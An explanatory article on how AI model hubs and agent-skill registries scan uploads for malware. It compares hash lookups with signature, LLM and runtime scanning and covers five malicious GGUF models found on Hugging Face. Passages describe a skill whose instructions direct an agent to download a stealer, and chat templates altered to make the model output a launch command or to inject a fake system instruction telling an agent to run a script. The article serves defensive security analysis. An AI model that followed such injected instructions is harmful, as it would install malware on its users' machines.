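# Hash lookups and full-bundle behavioural scanning on AI model and code hubs

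## What hashes, threat databases and scanners do

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish an AI model or dataset and anyone else can download it. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. A skill registry does the same for agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an AI agent how to do a task. Some of the uploaded files are malware, and the sites check for it in two main ways. A site can compute a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and look it up in a database of previously analysed files. Or it can send the whole package to an analyser that reads or runs it. The hash lookup is quick and reveals very little about the file, but it only helps if someone has already examined exactly the same file. Reading or running the package also works on new files, but it takes more time and computing and makes errors of its own.

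### What the sites host, and how a download can run code

The Hugging Face Hub holds models, datasets and small interactive apps. Hugging Face describes its repositories as version-controlled folders that can contain all of a user's files, so a "model" on the Hub is a folder. It may hold the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), configuration and perhaps Python scripts.

ClawHub is the public marketplace for skills that extend OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects suspicious files and many antivirus programs' verdicts on them, reports in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that OpenClaw can execute shell commands, change files and send network requests on those machines. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 67,453 skills from a snapshot of the registry taken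 on 31 May 2026. About a fifth of the skills include files other than the main instruction document, and only a tenth include code.

Loading a downloaded model can execute code without anyone choosing to run a program, usually because of the model's file format. Software saves a model by turning objects in memory into a string of bytes, and loads it by turning the bytes back into objects. Python's standard tool for this is pickle, which is also the default format for weights in the machine-learning library PyTorch. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle is a list of small instructions that Python carries out in order when it opens the file. A harmless pickle that stores one sentence needs only a few instructions. More complicated objects may need a function call to rebuild them, so the format also has instructions to import a function by name and call it with arguments from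 the file.

A pickle can run any Python code an attacker chooses, even though it refers to functions by name and never includes their code. Python has a built-in function that executes text as code, and a pickle can name that function and supply the text. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a pickle that prints a harmless message and then loads the data as the user expected, so the victim of a real attack might well notice nothing. Python's official documentation, *pickle*, warns readers never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source.

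Other model formats carry less of this risk. According to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), SafeTensors, which stores little besides weights, prevents code execution by design. Ali and Case also classify GGUF, a format for running language models locally, as weights-only, although a GGUF file also carries metadata and a chat template (text that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects). SavedModel, the format of Google's TensorFlow library, is harder to classify because it stores a graph of operations, and attackers can misuse legitimate operations to leak files or execute code.

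Scripts that ship with a model or dataset are a more obvious danger, because a loading script is an ordinary program that does whatever its writer wanted once the user, or a library acting for the user, runs it. Ali and Case describe an earlier detection tool, MalHug, whose makers examined dataset loading scripts and model files on Hugging Face and identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

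A skill's written instructions can themselves cause harm. In the open format that the AI company Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, with optional scripts and reference material. According to Agent Skills, the site that documents the format, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and then follows them, running any bundled code as needed. Koc and colleagues say that an installed skill becomes part of the agent's "effective program", and that its risk often lies in what the prose directs a capable agent to do.

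One skill on ClawHub presented itself as a Yahoo Finance tool. VirusTotal found almost no code in the package, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The instructions, however, required the user to download and run a program from elsewhere as a "setup" step. On Windows, several engines detect that program as a trojan. On a Mac, the instructions eventually led to a program, detected by 16 engines, that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The engines found nothing malicious in the package because the harmful programs were not in it. The only sign of them was the written instruction to download and run them.

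### How a hash identifies a file

A hash function turns a file of any practical length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that matters here, produces 256 bits whether the file contains a five-letter word or a model of many gigabytes. People usually write those bits as 64 hexadecimal digits (each digit, 0–9 or a–f, stands for four bits). *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, specifies the procedure. The computer pads the file to a whole number of 512-bit blocks, starts from eight fixed 32-bit words, and scrambles each block into those words in turn. The final contents of the eight words are the hash.

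Here are the hashes of two short texts that differ only in their first letter:

```
hello
2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824

Hello
185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

A capital H and a small h differ by a single bit in the standard text encoding, but the two hashes differ in 125 of their 256 bits, about as many as two unrelated random sequences would. Comparing the hashes therefore doesn't reveal that the texts were nearly the same.

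A matching hash is extremely strong evidence that two files are identical, but a hash that fails to match does not show whether the file is a slightly altered copy of known malware or something new. An attacker who changes one byte of a catalogued file produces a hash that is in no database, and so does an honest developer who saves a model again with one setting changed. Some fingerprints measure how similar files are, and VirusTotal stores a few of them, but a SHA-256 lookup does not use them.

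The chance that two different files share a hash by accident is small enough to ignore. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or roughly 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If hashes behave like random draws, the chance that some pair among n files collides is about n²/2²⁵⁷. VirusTotal's *Information about files* puts the service's collection at more than 2 billion files, and for n = 2 × 10⁹ the formula gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹. The formula doesn't cover deliberate collisions, because an attacker does not draw at random, but NIST describes it as computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, or to construct an input for a given hash.

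### How a threat database fills up, and what a lookup returns

A hash is useful for security only when somebody has attached a judgement to it. VirusTotal gets its judgements from other companies' products. *How it works*, on VirusTotal's site, says that anyone can submit a file through a web page, a browser extension or a program, and that more than 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists, along with other analysis tools, then examine it. The results go to the submitter and to the companies that supply the scanners. VirusTotal presents this as the original bargain, in which users got a report from many scanners and antivirus companies got fresh malware to study. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) puts the daily intake at more than two million samples.

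VirusTotal keeps the report of every scan and files it under the scanned file's SHA-256 hash. According to VirusTotal's *Searching*, anyone who has the hash can then fetch the latest report without sending the file again. The record includes the dates of the first submission and the most recent scan, and the number of engines that returned each outcome. It can also contain a summary by a language model and verdicts from sandboxes (isolated machines in which VirusTotal runs the file). A lookup can therefore return the results of quite deep analysis, provided that someone uploaded the same file earlier.

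There are three possible answers to a lookup.

**Known and flagged.** The database holds a record, and at least one engine calls the file malicious. In a sample report that VirusTotal uses to teach the layout, 44 of 60 scanners flag the file. A count that high leaves little doubt, but low counts are less conclusive. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* says that one flag in 60, or even five, does not automatically mean a file is bad, and that VirusTotal produces no verdicts of its own. Quintero and colleagues report that on 18 October 2025 VirusTotal received 9,981 programs for Apple devices that it had never seen before, and at least one engine flagged 67 of them. Thirty of the 67 were false alarms from Microsoft's engine alone, which Microsoft corrected on 31 October. These figures cover one day and one kind of file, so the proportion can't be assumed to hold for AI models.

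A file is **known and unflagged** when the database holds a record of it and no engine calls it malicious. VirusTotal marks each such engine result with a tick and deliberately avoids the word "clean". VirusTotal's *What does the green circle with a white tick mark icon mean?* explains that antivirus products only flag maliciousness and do not certify that a file is good. A file may also have no flags because engines did not check it, and the record has separate counts for engines that ran out of time and engines that do not support the file type. Model files are awkward for general antivirus products, and VirusTotal (2025) was still adding specialised scanners for model formats when its collaboration with Hugging Face began.

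Engines can also start flagging a file that has not changed. One of the Apple programs of 18 October downloads and executes a further script and sends data from the victim's machine to the attacker. No engine flagged it that day, but three did nine days later and eleven by 28 October, Quintero and colleagues report. Anyone who looked up the hash only on the first day would have been left with a result that wrongly suggested the file was safe. A second program from the same batch, which shows a fake login prompt to steal Adobe passwords, still had no detections on 3 November.

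**Unknown** means that the database holds no record of the file. VirusTotal returns error 404, "NotFoundError", when a program looks up something absent from its collection. (The label VERDICT_UNKNOWN instead marks a file that VirusTotal has in its collection but could not reach a verdict on.) A missing record gives almost no information about the file. Every new model is unknown when its maker first uploads it, and so is all malware that an attacker has just built or slightly altered.

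Neither "unflagged" nor "unknown" means safe, but a careful site could handle them differently. The engines have already scanned an unflagged file, though a later scan may change the result. The site can learn more about an unknown file, which the engines haven't scanned, only if someone sends it for analysis. It matters whether users can tell the two apart. On the Hub's own antivirus display, for example, a file without a badge may be in the queue, in the middle of a scan, or affected by a scanning error, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

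### Four levels of checking

Methods of checking an upload fall into a rough order of depth. Each deeper level needs to receive more.

| Level | What the checker must receive | What the checker works from |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lookup | The hash, 32 bytes | A record of an earlier analysis, if one exists |
| Signatures and static rules | The file | Known byte patterns, imported functions, file structure |
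| LLM code reading | The package, including its written instructions | What the code and prose would do if someone followed them |
| Runtime analysis | The package and a setting in which it will run | What the package did during the run |

Hugging Face checks the files it hosts against VirusTotal by looking up their hashes. ClawHub also starts with a lookup, but uploads the whole skill if VirusTotal has no record of it or no language-model verdict on it, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the arrangement.

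Signatures are patterns that antivirus companies extract from known malware. Unlike a hash, a signature can match many variants of a file, because it describes only a telltale part. Hugging Face runs the open-source antivirus ClamAV on every file at each commit (each saved change to a repository). ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so Hugging Face added a static check, which inspects a file's contents without running it. This check lists the functions a pickle would import and highlights any that look suspicious. ClawHub runs similar static checks on skills, using patterns for dangerous commands, access to credentials and untrusted download sources.

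Lists of forbidden functions have well-known gaps. Attackers can use a different function that does the same job, wrap the file in packaging that the scanner does not open, or damage the file so that the scanner fails but the loading software still works. Longer lists only partly solve this because, as Ali and Case point out, the same function can be benign or malicious depending on its arguments. Permitting only approved functions can block benign models too. Ali and Case cite PickleBall, a tool that works out which functions a given kind of model needs and blocks the rest. It stopped the malicious files in its evaluation but also failed to load 20% of the benign models.

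LLM code reading is a form of static analysis in which a language model reads the code and describes what the package would do. VirusTotal's Code Insight does this with Google's Gemini models. For a skill, it reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts and resources that file refers to, which is how it caught the fake Yahoo Finance tool that the engines had passed. Large compiled programs do not fit into a model's input, so Quintero and colleagues first extract entry points, imported functions, revealing text strings and summaries of selected functions, and give Gemini only those.

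In their one-day test, Code Insight flagged 164 of the 9,981 Apple programs as malicious, while the engines flagged 67. Nearly 100 of the 164 had not been flagged by any engine. Some were clearly malware, and many were less clear-cut, such as adware and licence-key generators. At least one was a harmless component of a programming tool; the model described its functions correctly but wrongly judged it malicious. The post does not report how many of the 164 verdicts were correct, so it does not establish how often Code Insight is right.

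Runtime analysis opens the file in a sandbox and records which other files it accesses, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. Disguising the code does not help an attacker much, because the code has to act eventually. But a hidden payload may do nothing until the model runs in a particular software framework with a plausible input, such as an image or a sentence, and the recording will not reveal a payload that stays inactive during the test. The recording also needs interpretation, because loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, mostly from the framework. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that monitored loading for suspicious requests, and 84% of the models it flagged were false positives.

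People use "behavioural" for both of the last two levels. OpenClaw lists "behavioral analysis" among the benefits of Code Insight, which reads a skill without running it. Ali and Case use "behavioral" for a system that loads a model and watches it. A site that claims to perform behavioural scanning therefore may not have run the upload. Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's three scanners: VirusTotal, static analysis and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. They write that none of the three fully observes what an agent does when it executes a skill.

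## Hugging Face: looking up file hashes in VirusTotal

Hugging Face began showing VirusTotal results on its own pages in October 2025. xcid and bquintero (2025) announced this on Hugging Face's blog on 22 October, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*. (Both names are user names, and bquintero writes as a guest from VirusTotal.) They describe a hash lookup, which is much less than their opening summary suggests. In that summary, they wrote that all of the Hub's public model and dataset repositories, more than 2.2 million of them, were now "being continuously scanned with VirusTotal".

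### What happens when someone opens a page

When somebody opens the page of a repository, directory or file, the Hub compares the hashes of the corresponding files with VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with the same hash, the Hub retrieves and displays the result. Besides a status, the result may include the number of engines that flagged the file, its connections to other known malware, and any attack campaign that researchers have tied it to. According to VirusTotal, visitors can follow a link to the full public report when a file has detections. The Hub does not send the file's contents to VirusTotal, and Hugging Face says this protects users' privacy.

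Looking up file hashes takes the Hub little computing. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the Hub already identifies large files by their SHA-256 hashes, so it can look up a model of many gigabytes without reading it again. It identifies small files by the hashes that Git, the version-control system, assigns. Git calculates these differently, so the Hub would need to compute a separate SHA-256 hash for each small file, which takes almost no time.

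xcid and bquintero describe the status as "clean or malicious", although VirusTotal itself avoids the word "clean". The two labels also leave out the case in which VirusTotal has no record of the file, and the post does not explain what a visitor sees then.

### Is the Hub "continuously scanned"?

According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal first searches its records for a submitted file's hash and forwards the file to outside security vendors only if it finds no match. The Hub's lookup searches for the hash but never forwards the file. If VirusTotal has never received a file, it remains unexamined there, however many people open its Hub page, until someone such as a researcher, a company that checks its staff's downloads, or a cautious user submits an identical copy another way.

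"Continuously" is partly accurate. The Hub fetches results when someone visits a page, so the page can show a detection an engine added months after the upload, without Hugging Face scanning the file again. But a visit is the only trigger that xcid and bquintero describe. Their post doesn't mention a background process that works through all 2.2 million repositories, and without one, a repository that nobody opens would get no lookup. It would be more accurate to say that the Hub checks public files against VirusTotal's existing records when someone looks at them.

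Many users never look at the scan results, because developers often copy a model's name into a script and let a software library fetch the files. The documentation for Hugging Face's own Python library lists the options of its download function, such as the file's name, the version wanted and the folder to save it in, and none of them concerns scan results. The function reports an error if the repository or file doesn't exist, but the documentation lists no error for a file that a scanner has flagged.

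A program can get scan results without downloading the files by using a different function, which returns information about them. The results are off by default, and a request that includes them returns 50 files at a time instead of 1,000 because, according to Hugging Face, supplying them takes more server resources. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloads models from the command line asks how to see the results before fetching something malicious, and the reply points to this option. Someone who knows about the option can write a script that checks the results before downloading. The documentation does not specify whether the results include VirusTotal's, but a script could also query VirusTotal directly. xcid and bquintero suggest that organisations build such checks into their automated pipelines.

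The Hub's older scanners have the same limitation, since a script that never opens the page does not encounter their warnings. A month before the VirusTotal announcement, the security company Trail of Bits noted in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that those scanners warn people who browse the Hub by placing a small tag beside an unsafe file.

### How much malware a lookup can catch

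The lookup produces a warning about a malicious file only if VirusTotal already holds that exact file and at least one engine flags it. Its coverage, meaning the share of malicious files that it warns about, is therefore a product:

```
coverage = P(known | malicious) × P(flagged | known and malicious)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". The first factor is the chance that a malicious file is already in the database, and the second is the chance that engines flag a malicious file that is in the database. Because the second factor applies only to files in the database, multiplying the two does not assume that they are independent.

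Suppose the Hub contained 1,000 malicious files, VirusTotal held exact copies of 300 of them, and its engines flagged 80% of those. All these numbers are hypothetical. Coverage would be 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, and the files would divide as follows:

| Result of the lookup (hypothetical) | Malicious files |
|---|---|
| VirusTotal has a record, and an engine flags the file | 240 |
| VirusTotal has a record, but no engine flags the file | 60 |
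| VirusTotal has no record | 700 |

Perfect engines would raise coverage only from 24% to 30%, because they cannot flag files that VirusTotal does not hold. Doubling the share of files known to VirusTotal to 60%, with the same imperfect engines, would raise coverage to 48%.

The first factor is easy to confuse with the overall hit rate, which is the share of all Hub files that VirusTotal has on record, but the two could differ widely. Popular, harmless models have been available for a while and have many downloaders, any of whom might have submitted them, while a malicious file uploaded this morning has had little time to be downloaded or submitted. If VirusTotal had 60% of all Hub files on record but only 10% of the malicious ones (again hypothetically), coverage would be 8%. Using the overall rate in the formula would give 48%, six times the correct figure. It could also underestimate coverage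 if most attackers on the Hub uploaded old malware unchanged.

Neither Hugging Face nor VirusTotal appears to have published the share of Hub files that have a VirusTotal record, or the share of malicious files that had one before they were discovered. Their announcements don't give the first figure, and no independent measurement seems to have come out since. Measuring both would not be difficult. Researchers could look up the hashes of a random sample of public files and report the share with a record by file type and age. They would then need to do the same for files that analysts had confirmed as malicious, checking whether VirusTotal had a record before the discovery, because a discovery often leads someone to submit the file. Weighting the results by downloads would also help, since one malicious file with a thousand downloads matters more than several that nobody downloaded.

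Accuracy can be misleading when a tool often returns no answer. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source file scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, grouped into families of related files. ModelScan, one of the tools that VirusTotal was adding when the collaboration began, returned a verdict on 67 of the 135 families with a known correct label, and all 67 verdicts were right. But it returned a verdict on only 22 of the 70 malicious families, so it caught 31% of them despite its perfect accuracy score. A hash lookup could easily perform similarly, giving very reliable warnings about the files it recognises and no information about the rest.

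### The scanners that read the files

Hugging Face also runs several checks that, unlike the hash lookup, read file contents. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared Hugging Face with Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub and Keras Hub, and found that only Hugging Face had documented scanning.

The ClamAV scan that follows each commit can take up to a few minutes. If it finds even one unsafe file, the Hub warns users of the repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again. That advice implies the file can stay up until the owner acts.

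Hugging Face's documentation may be out of date in still describing ClamAV as not covering pickle exploits. Cisco, whose security research group Talos provides ClamAV, has announced an update that detects risky code in common pickle-based model files within milliseconds. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, welcomes the update as protection against traditional malware and threats specific to AI models.

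The pickle scan highlights imports based on lists of safe and unsafe ones, which Hugging Face maintains on a "best-effort" basis. The company does not audit Python packages for safety, warns that the scan is not foolproof, and leaves the final decision to the user.

Two outside companies also supply scanners, and they disagree about what deserves a warning. Protect AI has scanned public repositories with its Guardian product since October 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company, Guardian catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, Guardian flagged issues in about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned.

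By comparison, the MalHug project identified 91 malicious models, only about 0.013% of its total. The two projects used different methods, but much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Guardian treats any ability to execute arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because an attacker can disguise harmful code as something innocent. That policy is defensible for a cautious company, but it means that the figure of 51,700 flagged models is not a count of malware.

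Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so when JFrog's scanner finds code in a model file, it parses the code and looks for malicious use. JFrog (2025) reports that this eliminates 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's own product, Xray, does not, or the other way around.

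Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners with models that exploited flaws they had just discovered in two loading tools, Keras and Skops (a library for sharing models built with scikit-learn). ClamAV flagged none of the test models, and the results from Protect AI and JFrog were mixed. They concluded that an attacker could have distributed such exploits through the Hub undetected, and they reported the flaws to the developers. The test was hard because the scanners had to recognise unpublished techniques. It also provides little evidence about Cisco's claim for ClamAV, which concerns pickle-based files. But a hash lookup would have done no better, because the files were new.

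The Hub's overall label follows the most severe result from any scanner, so it catches every malicious file that at least one scanner flags but also repeats every scanner's false alarms. Lan and colleagues measured both effects in their benchmark. ModelAudit, the most thorough of their three scanners, flagged all 70 malicious families but also 60 of the 65 benign ones. Adding the other two scanners changed neither number. The benign files it flagged contained harmless custom code of a kind that cautious scanners tend to flag, so 60 out of 65 should not be read as a false-alarm rate for the Hub. The VirusTotal lookup therefore helps only to the extent that it flags malicious files the other scanners miss.

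Some VirusTotal results will duplicate the Hub's own scans. Both use ClamAV, so a VirusTotal detection that comes only from ClamAV adds no new information. VirusTotal was also adding picklescan, which the Hub already uses. The lookup is likely to add most for conventional malware, such as a Windows program or an infected archive in a model repository. Dozens of VirusTotal's engines specialise in such files, and one of them may have already scanned the same file from another source.

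### The case for looking up hashes anyway

A hash lookup takes very little time. Lan and colleagues recorded median scanning times of 65 milliseconds for Fickling, just under a second for ModelAudit, and 14.3 seconds for ModelScan. Hugging Face and VirusTotal have not given a time for their lookups, but Protect AI reports answering 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. At that speed it was presumably returning stored results, as a hash lookup does.

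A 14.3-second scan takes roughly 1,800 times as long as a 7.94-millisecond lookup. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. Running one lookup for each, one after another, would take about seven hours, while running one scan for each would take about 540 days. These totals illustrate the difference in scale but don't estimate the actual cost of either job, because real repositories contain many files and the work could run on many machines at once.

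Lookups also avoid repeated work. People copy popular models into new repositories and rename them, but this does not change the files' hashes. One analysis therefore covers every identical copy on the Hub, including unchanged files in later versions of a repository. In an example from Hugging Face's library documentation, two successive versions of a small language model share one 321-megabyte weights file, which would need only one analysis.

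The same property lets the lookup catch reused malware, since a catalogued file uploaded unchanged will match its existing record under any name. A match with many detections is about as strong as any automated evidence that a file is malicious. The record may also name the campaign behind the file, which a new scan of that file alone would be unlikely to identify. Attackers can avoid a match by changing a byte, or by attaching a known malicious program to the end of a model file, as Düzgün found in two GGUF models. The lookup is still worthwhile for catching unaltered copies.

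The better argument against the lookup is that people may misinterpret it. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-oriented wording in documentation made them more inclined to trust loading settings that the researchers had shown to be weak. The survey did not cover VirusTotal results, but a user who reads "continuously scanned" and then sees no warning could well make the same mistake. The problem is with the description, and Hugging Face could easily fix it by showing "VirusTotal has no record of this file" wherever that is true.

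### Changes in 2026

Hugging Face does not seem to have published a fuller account of the integration since the October 2025 announcement, so that post remains the main public description of how the lookups work. In July 2026, the security section of Hugging Face's documentation had pages on malware scanning, pickle scanning, leaked passwords and keys, Protect AI and JFrog, but none on VirusTotal. The lack of a page does not show that the lookups have stopped.

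In March 2025, Hugging Face's documentation described ClamAV scans as starting at each commit "or when you visit a repository page". The 2026 version mentions only commits. If that wording is exact, opening an old file's page no longer triggers a new ClamAV scan, even if ClamAV has become able to detect the file since it was uploaded. The VirusTotal lookup would then matter somewhat more for old files, because a visit still retrieves whatever VirusTotal currently has on record.

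NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that the company could help improve the platform's reliability and safety, among other things. He announced no change to malware scanning and gave no date for completing the purchase. NVIDIA makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners ClawHub uses on agent skills, but Huang did not mention bringing it to the Hub.

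Public criticism since the deal has also concerned a different kind of safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the Hub still offered many models whose makers had removed their safeguards, including some advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face had taken down one such model in early October. Malware scanning does not address this, because a model that helps with attacks can be a file of weights that is harmless to load.

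## When the file is new: malware inside five altered GGUF models

On 27 November 2026, Düzgün, writing for the security research project Malspark, reported five malicious GGUF models on the Hugging Face Hub. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or similar, meaning that someone had modified the original model to stop it refusing certain requests. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. A hash lookup had almost no chance of recognising these files when they appeared, because the attackers had only just made them.

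### What the scan found

Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Reading them all at a gigabyte per second would take about a month. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), Malspark instead requested only the header and the end of each file, and examined 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. A manual review then removed research samples and repositories that exist to test security tools, leaving the five altered models.

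That is about one in 45,000 of the repositories with GGUF files, but it isn't an estimate of how common malware is in them. For example, a scan that reads only the two ends of a file would miss a program in the middle of the weights.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is a count of downloads from Hugging Face, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The count rose from 1,502 during the scan to 2,428 a day later. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives a total of 2,807 for 28 November, by which time Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

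Two accounts published the altered models. One, Mir2k, published two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Both files contained a Windows program after the weights. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer, steals saved passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header lists, so it ignores the extra program and the model answers normally.

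The program does not start on its own when the model is loaded, so the attacker also altered the chat template to instruct the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user runs that command, it extracts the program from the model file and starts it.

The other account, timdedid, published the same small model in three repositories, with 482 downloads in total. When a user's message contains a certain common phrase, the template in these files inserts a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The files themselves contain no hidden program, and the attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

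Researchers had already demonstrated attacks through chat templates. The AI security company Pillar Security described one in July 2025, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run models). Their altered models kept the original weights and behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared. Düzgün's report describes real attacks on the Hub. He found no earlier public report of one that combined a program at the end of a model file with a template that the attacker switched on days later.

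### Why the hash of the whole file does not match

By the time the SHA-256 calculation reaches the hidden program, its state already depends on gigabytes of model data, so the final hash has no recognisable relation to the program's own hash. This would be true even if the attacker had embedded the program unchanged and VirusTotal had held a record of it for years.

NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that GGUF keeps everything in a single file, while a typical SafeTensors repository keeps its settings in separate small files. Editing a few lines of the template therefore gives the entire GGUF model a new hash, whereas the same edit in a SafeTensors repository would usually leave the hashes of the weights files unchanged.

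Mir2k's operator uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates. The operator replaced both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later. Each model file therefore had at least three hashes within a few days. In the table, different letters stand for unrelated hashes.

| File | Template | After the weights | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the attacker's changes | Harmless | Nothing | A |
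| Mir2k's first upload | Harmless | Hidden program | B |
| After the first edit on 26 November | Malicious | Hidden program | C |
| After the second edit | Malicious, revised | Hidden program | D |
| The hidden program by itself | None | Not applicable | E |

If a user had sent version B to VirusTotal on 25 November and several engines had flagged it, that record would have stopped matching the Hub's copy the next day, just as the attack became active. In the coverage formula for hash lookups, the chance that the database already has a record of the file drops back to nearly zero after every edit.

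Antivirus signatures avoid part of this problem because they look for known sequences of bytes anywhere in a file. Mir2k's first model contained the program uncompressed, so a scanner with a suitable signature could have found it by reading the whole file. A scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it, because about half a megabyte of filler followed the program. The second model contained a compressed copy. Compression replaces repeated sequences with short references and encodes the rest in fewer bits, so the sequences that a signature describes no longer appear. Antivirus software can unpack an ordinary archive before searching it, but this compressed data had no label to show what it was.

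Exact matching became useful as soon as Malspark published the hashes. The three timdedid files were identical, so one hash identified all of them. It also identified a copy on Ollama, a service and program for running models locally. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) describes requesting only that model's manifest, which lists its parts and their hashes, and finding that the model file's SHA-256 hash matched the one Malspark had reported. He did this without downloading the model or running any analysis. The model was still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads.

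### What the scanners reported

Nobody appears to have published a VirusTotal result for any of the five files from before Malspark's report, so it is unclear whether VirusTotal had no record of them or had records with no detections. Having no record is more likely for files a few days old, but that is a guess.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files while they were online. Faisal reports the same and attributes it to the researcher's tests, but neither account names the antivirus products. Düzgün's summary says only that antivirus engines do not detect the *compressed* program. If they also missed the uncompressed program, they must have done so for another reason.

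File size is a possible reason. Cornelißen writes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the Hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. An undated version of Hugging Face's malware scanning page mentions no limit and says the scanner checks every file. In an undated thread titled *ClamAV* on the company's forum, a user reports that ClamAV cannot scan anything over 2 GB and asks how the Hub handles larger models. One of Mir2k's models is a version of Qwen 3.5 with about nine billion parameters, and a comparable version on Ollama is 6.6 GB. If Mir2k's file was a similar size and the limit applied, ClamAV never examined the part containing the program.

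This would be a serious gap, since many useful language models are larger than 2 GB. Most users would not notice it, because a skipped file would carry no warning.

Size explains the timdedid models less well. A model with 1.7 billion parameters takes up about 1.7 GB at one byte per parameter, and less at lower precision. But an antivirus engine would have found no malicious program in these files, only a template with some unusual text.

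Scanners made for AI models mostly look for a different danger. Pickle scanners don't help here, because a GGUF file isn't a pickle. JFrog's scanner accepts GGUF files, but it flags models that execute code while loading, which none of these five did. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* covers chat templates and warns about the risks of processing one outside a sandbox. The templates in this campaign didn't need to escape a sandbox, because they used ordinary template features to add text to a conversation. The harm came later, when a person or an agent acted on that text.

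Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, gives the same explanation in a vulnerability entry. It says models with malicious templates pass automated scans on Hugging Face because the templates are valid and contain no conventional malware. So at least for the three timdedid models, the lack of a warning does not suggest that the scanners malfunctioned, since they were checking for something else.

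### Hashing the parts separately

A checker can do better than a whole-file lookup without running the model. For example, it can separately hash the GGUF file's template, each block of weights, and any data left over at the end. If a database lists the hidden program as a separate file, the program's hash can then match inside any model that contains it. ThreatRoundup lists a SHA-256 hash for Mir2k's program alone.

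Finding where each part begins and ends is difficult. In Mir2k's first model, hashing everything after the weights would include the filler with the program and give another unknown hash. The checker would have to work out the program's length from its header and hash only the program. In the second model, it would have to detect the compressed data and unpack it first. Both are feasible, but an attacker can keep adding layers. An attacker can also rebuild the program with one byte changed, which would make the program's hash unknown too.

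Separate hashes look more promising for templates, because a site can list approved ones instead of trying to list every bad one. People who republish a model in another format usually have no reason to change its template, so the template's hash should match the original maker's. Pillar Security reports that in January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantised models (versions that store the weights less precisely to save space), and that around 2,600 of them included distinct chat templates. If a few thousand templates do cover most of the collection, people could review them all. An unlisted template might only contain a bug fix, but it is short enough to read.

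### Similarity hashes

Similarity hashes deal with small changes by giving similar files similar fingerprints. The best known are probably ssdeep, which Jesse Kornblum introduced in 2006, and TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro.

ssdeep divides a file into pieces and represents each piece by one character. To decide where to cut, it slides a seven-byte window along the file and ends a piece whenever the bytes in the window produce a certain value. The cuts therefore depend on the nearby content and not on the distance from the start. If someone inserts a paragraph near the beginning, the later cuts move along with the content, and most of the characters stay the same.

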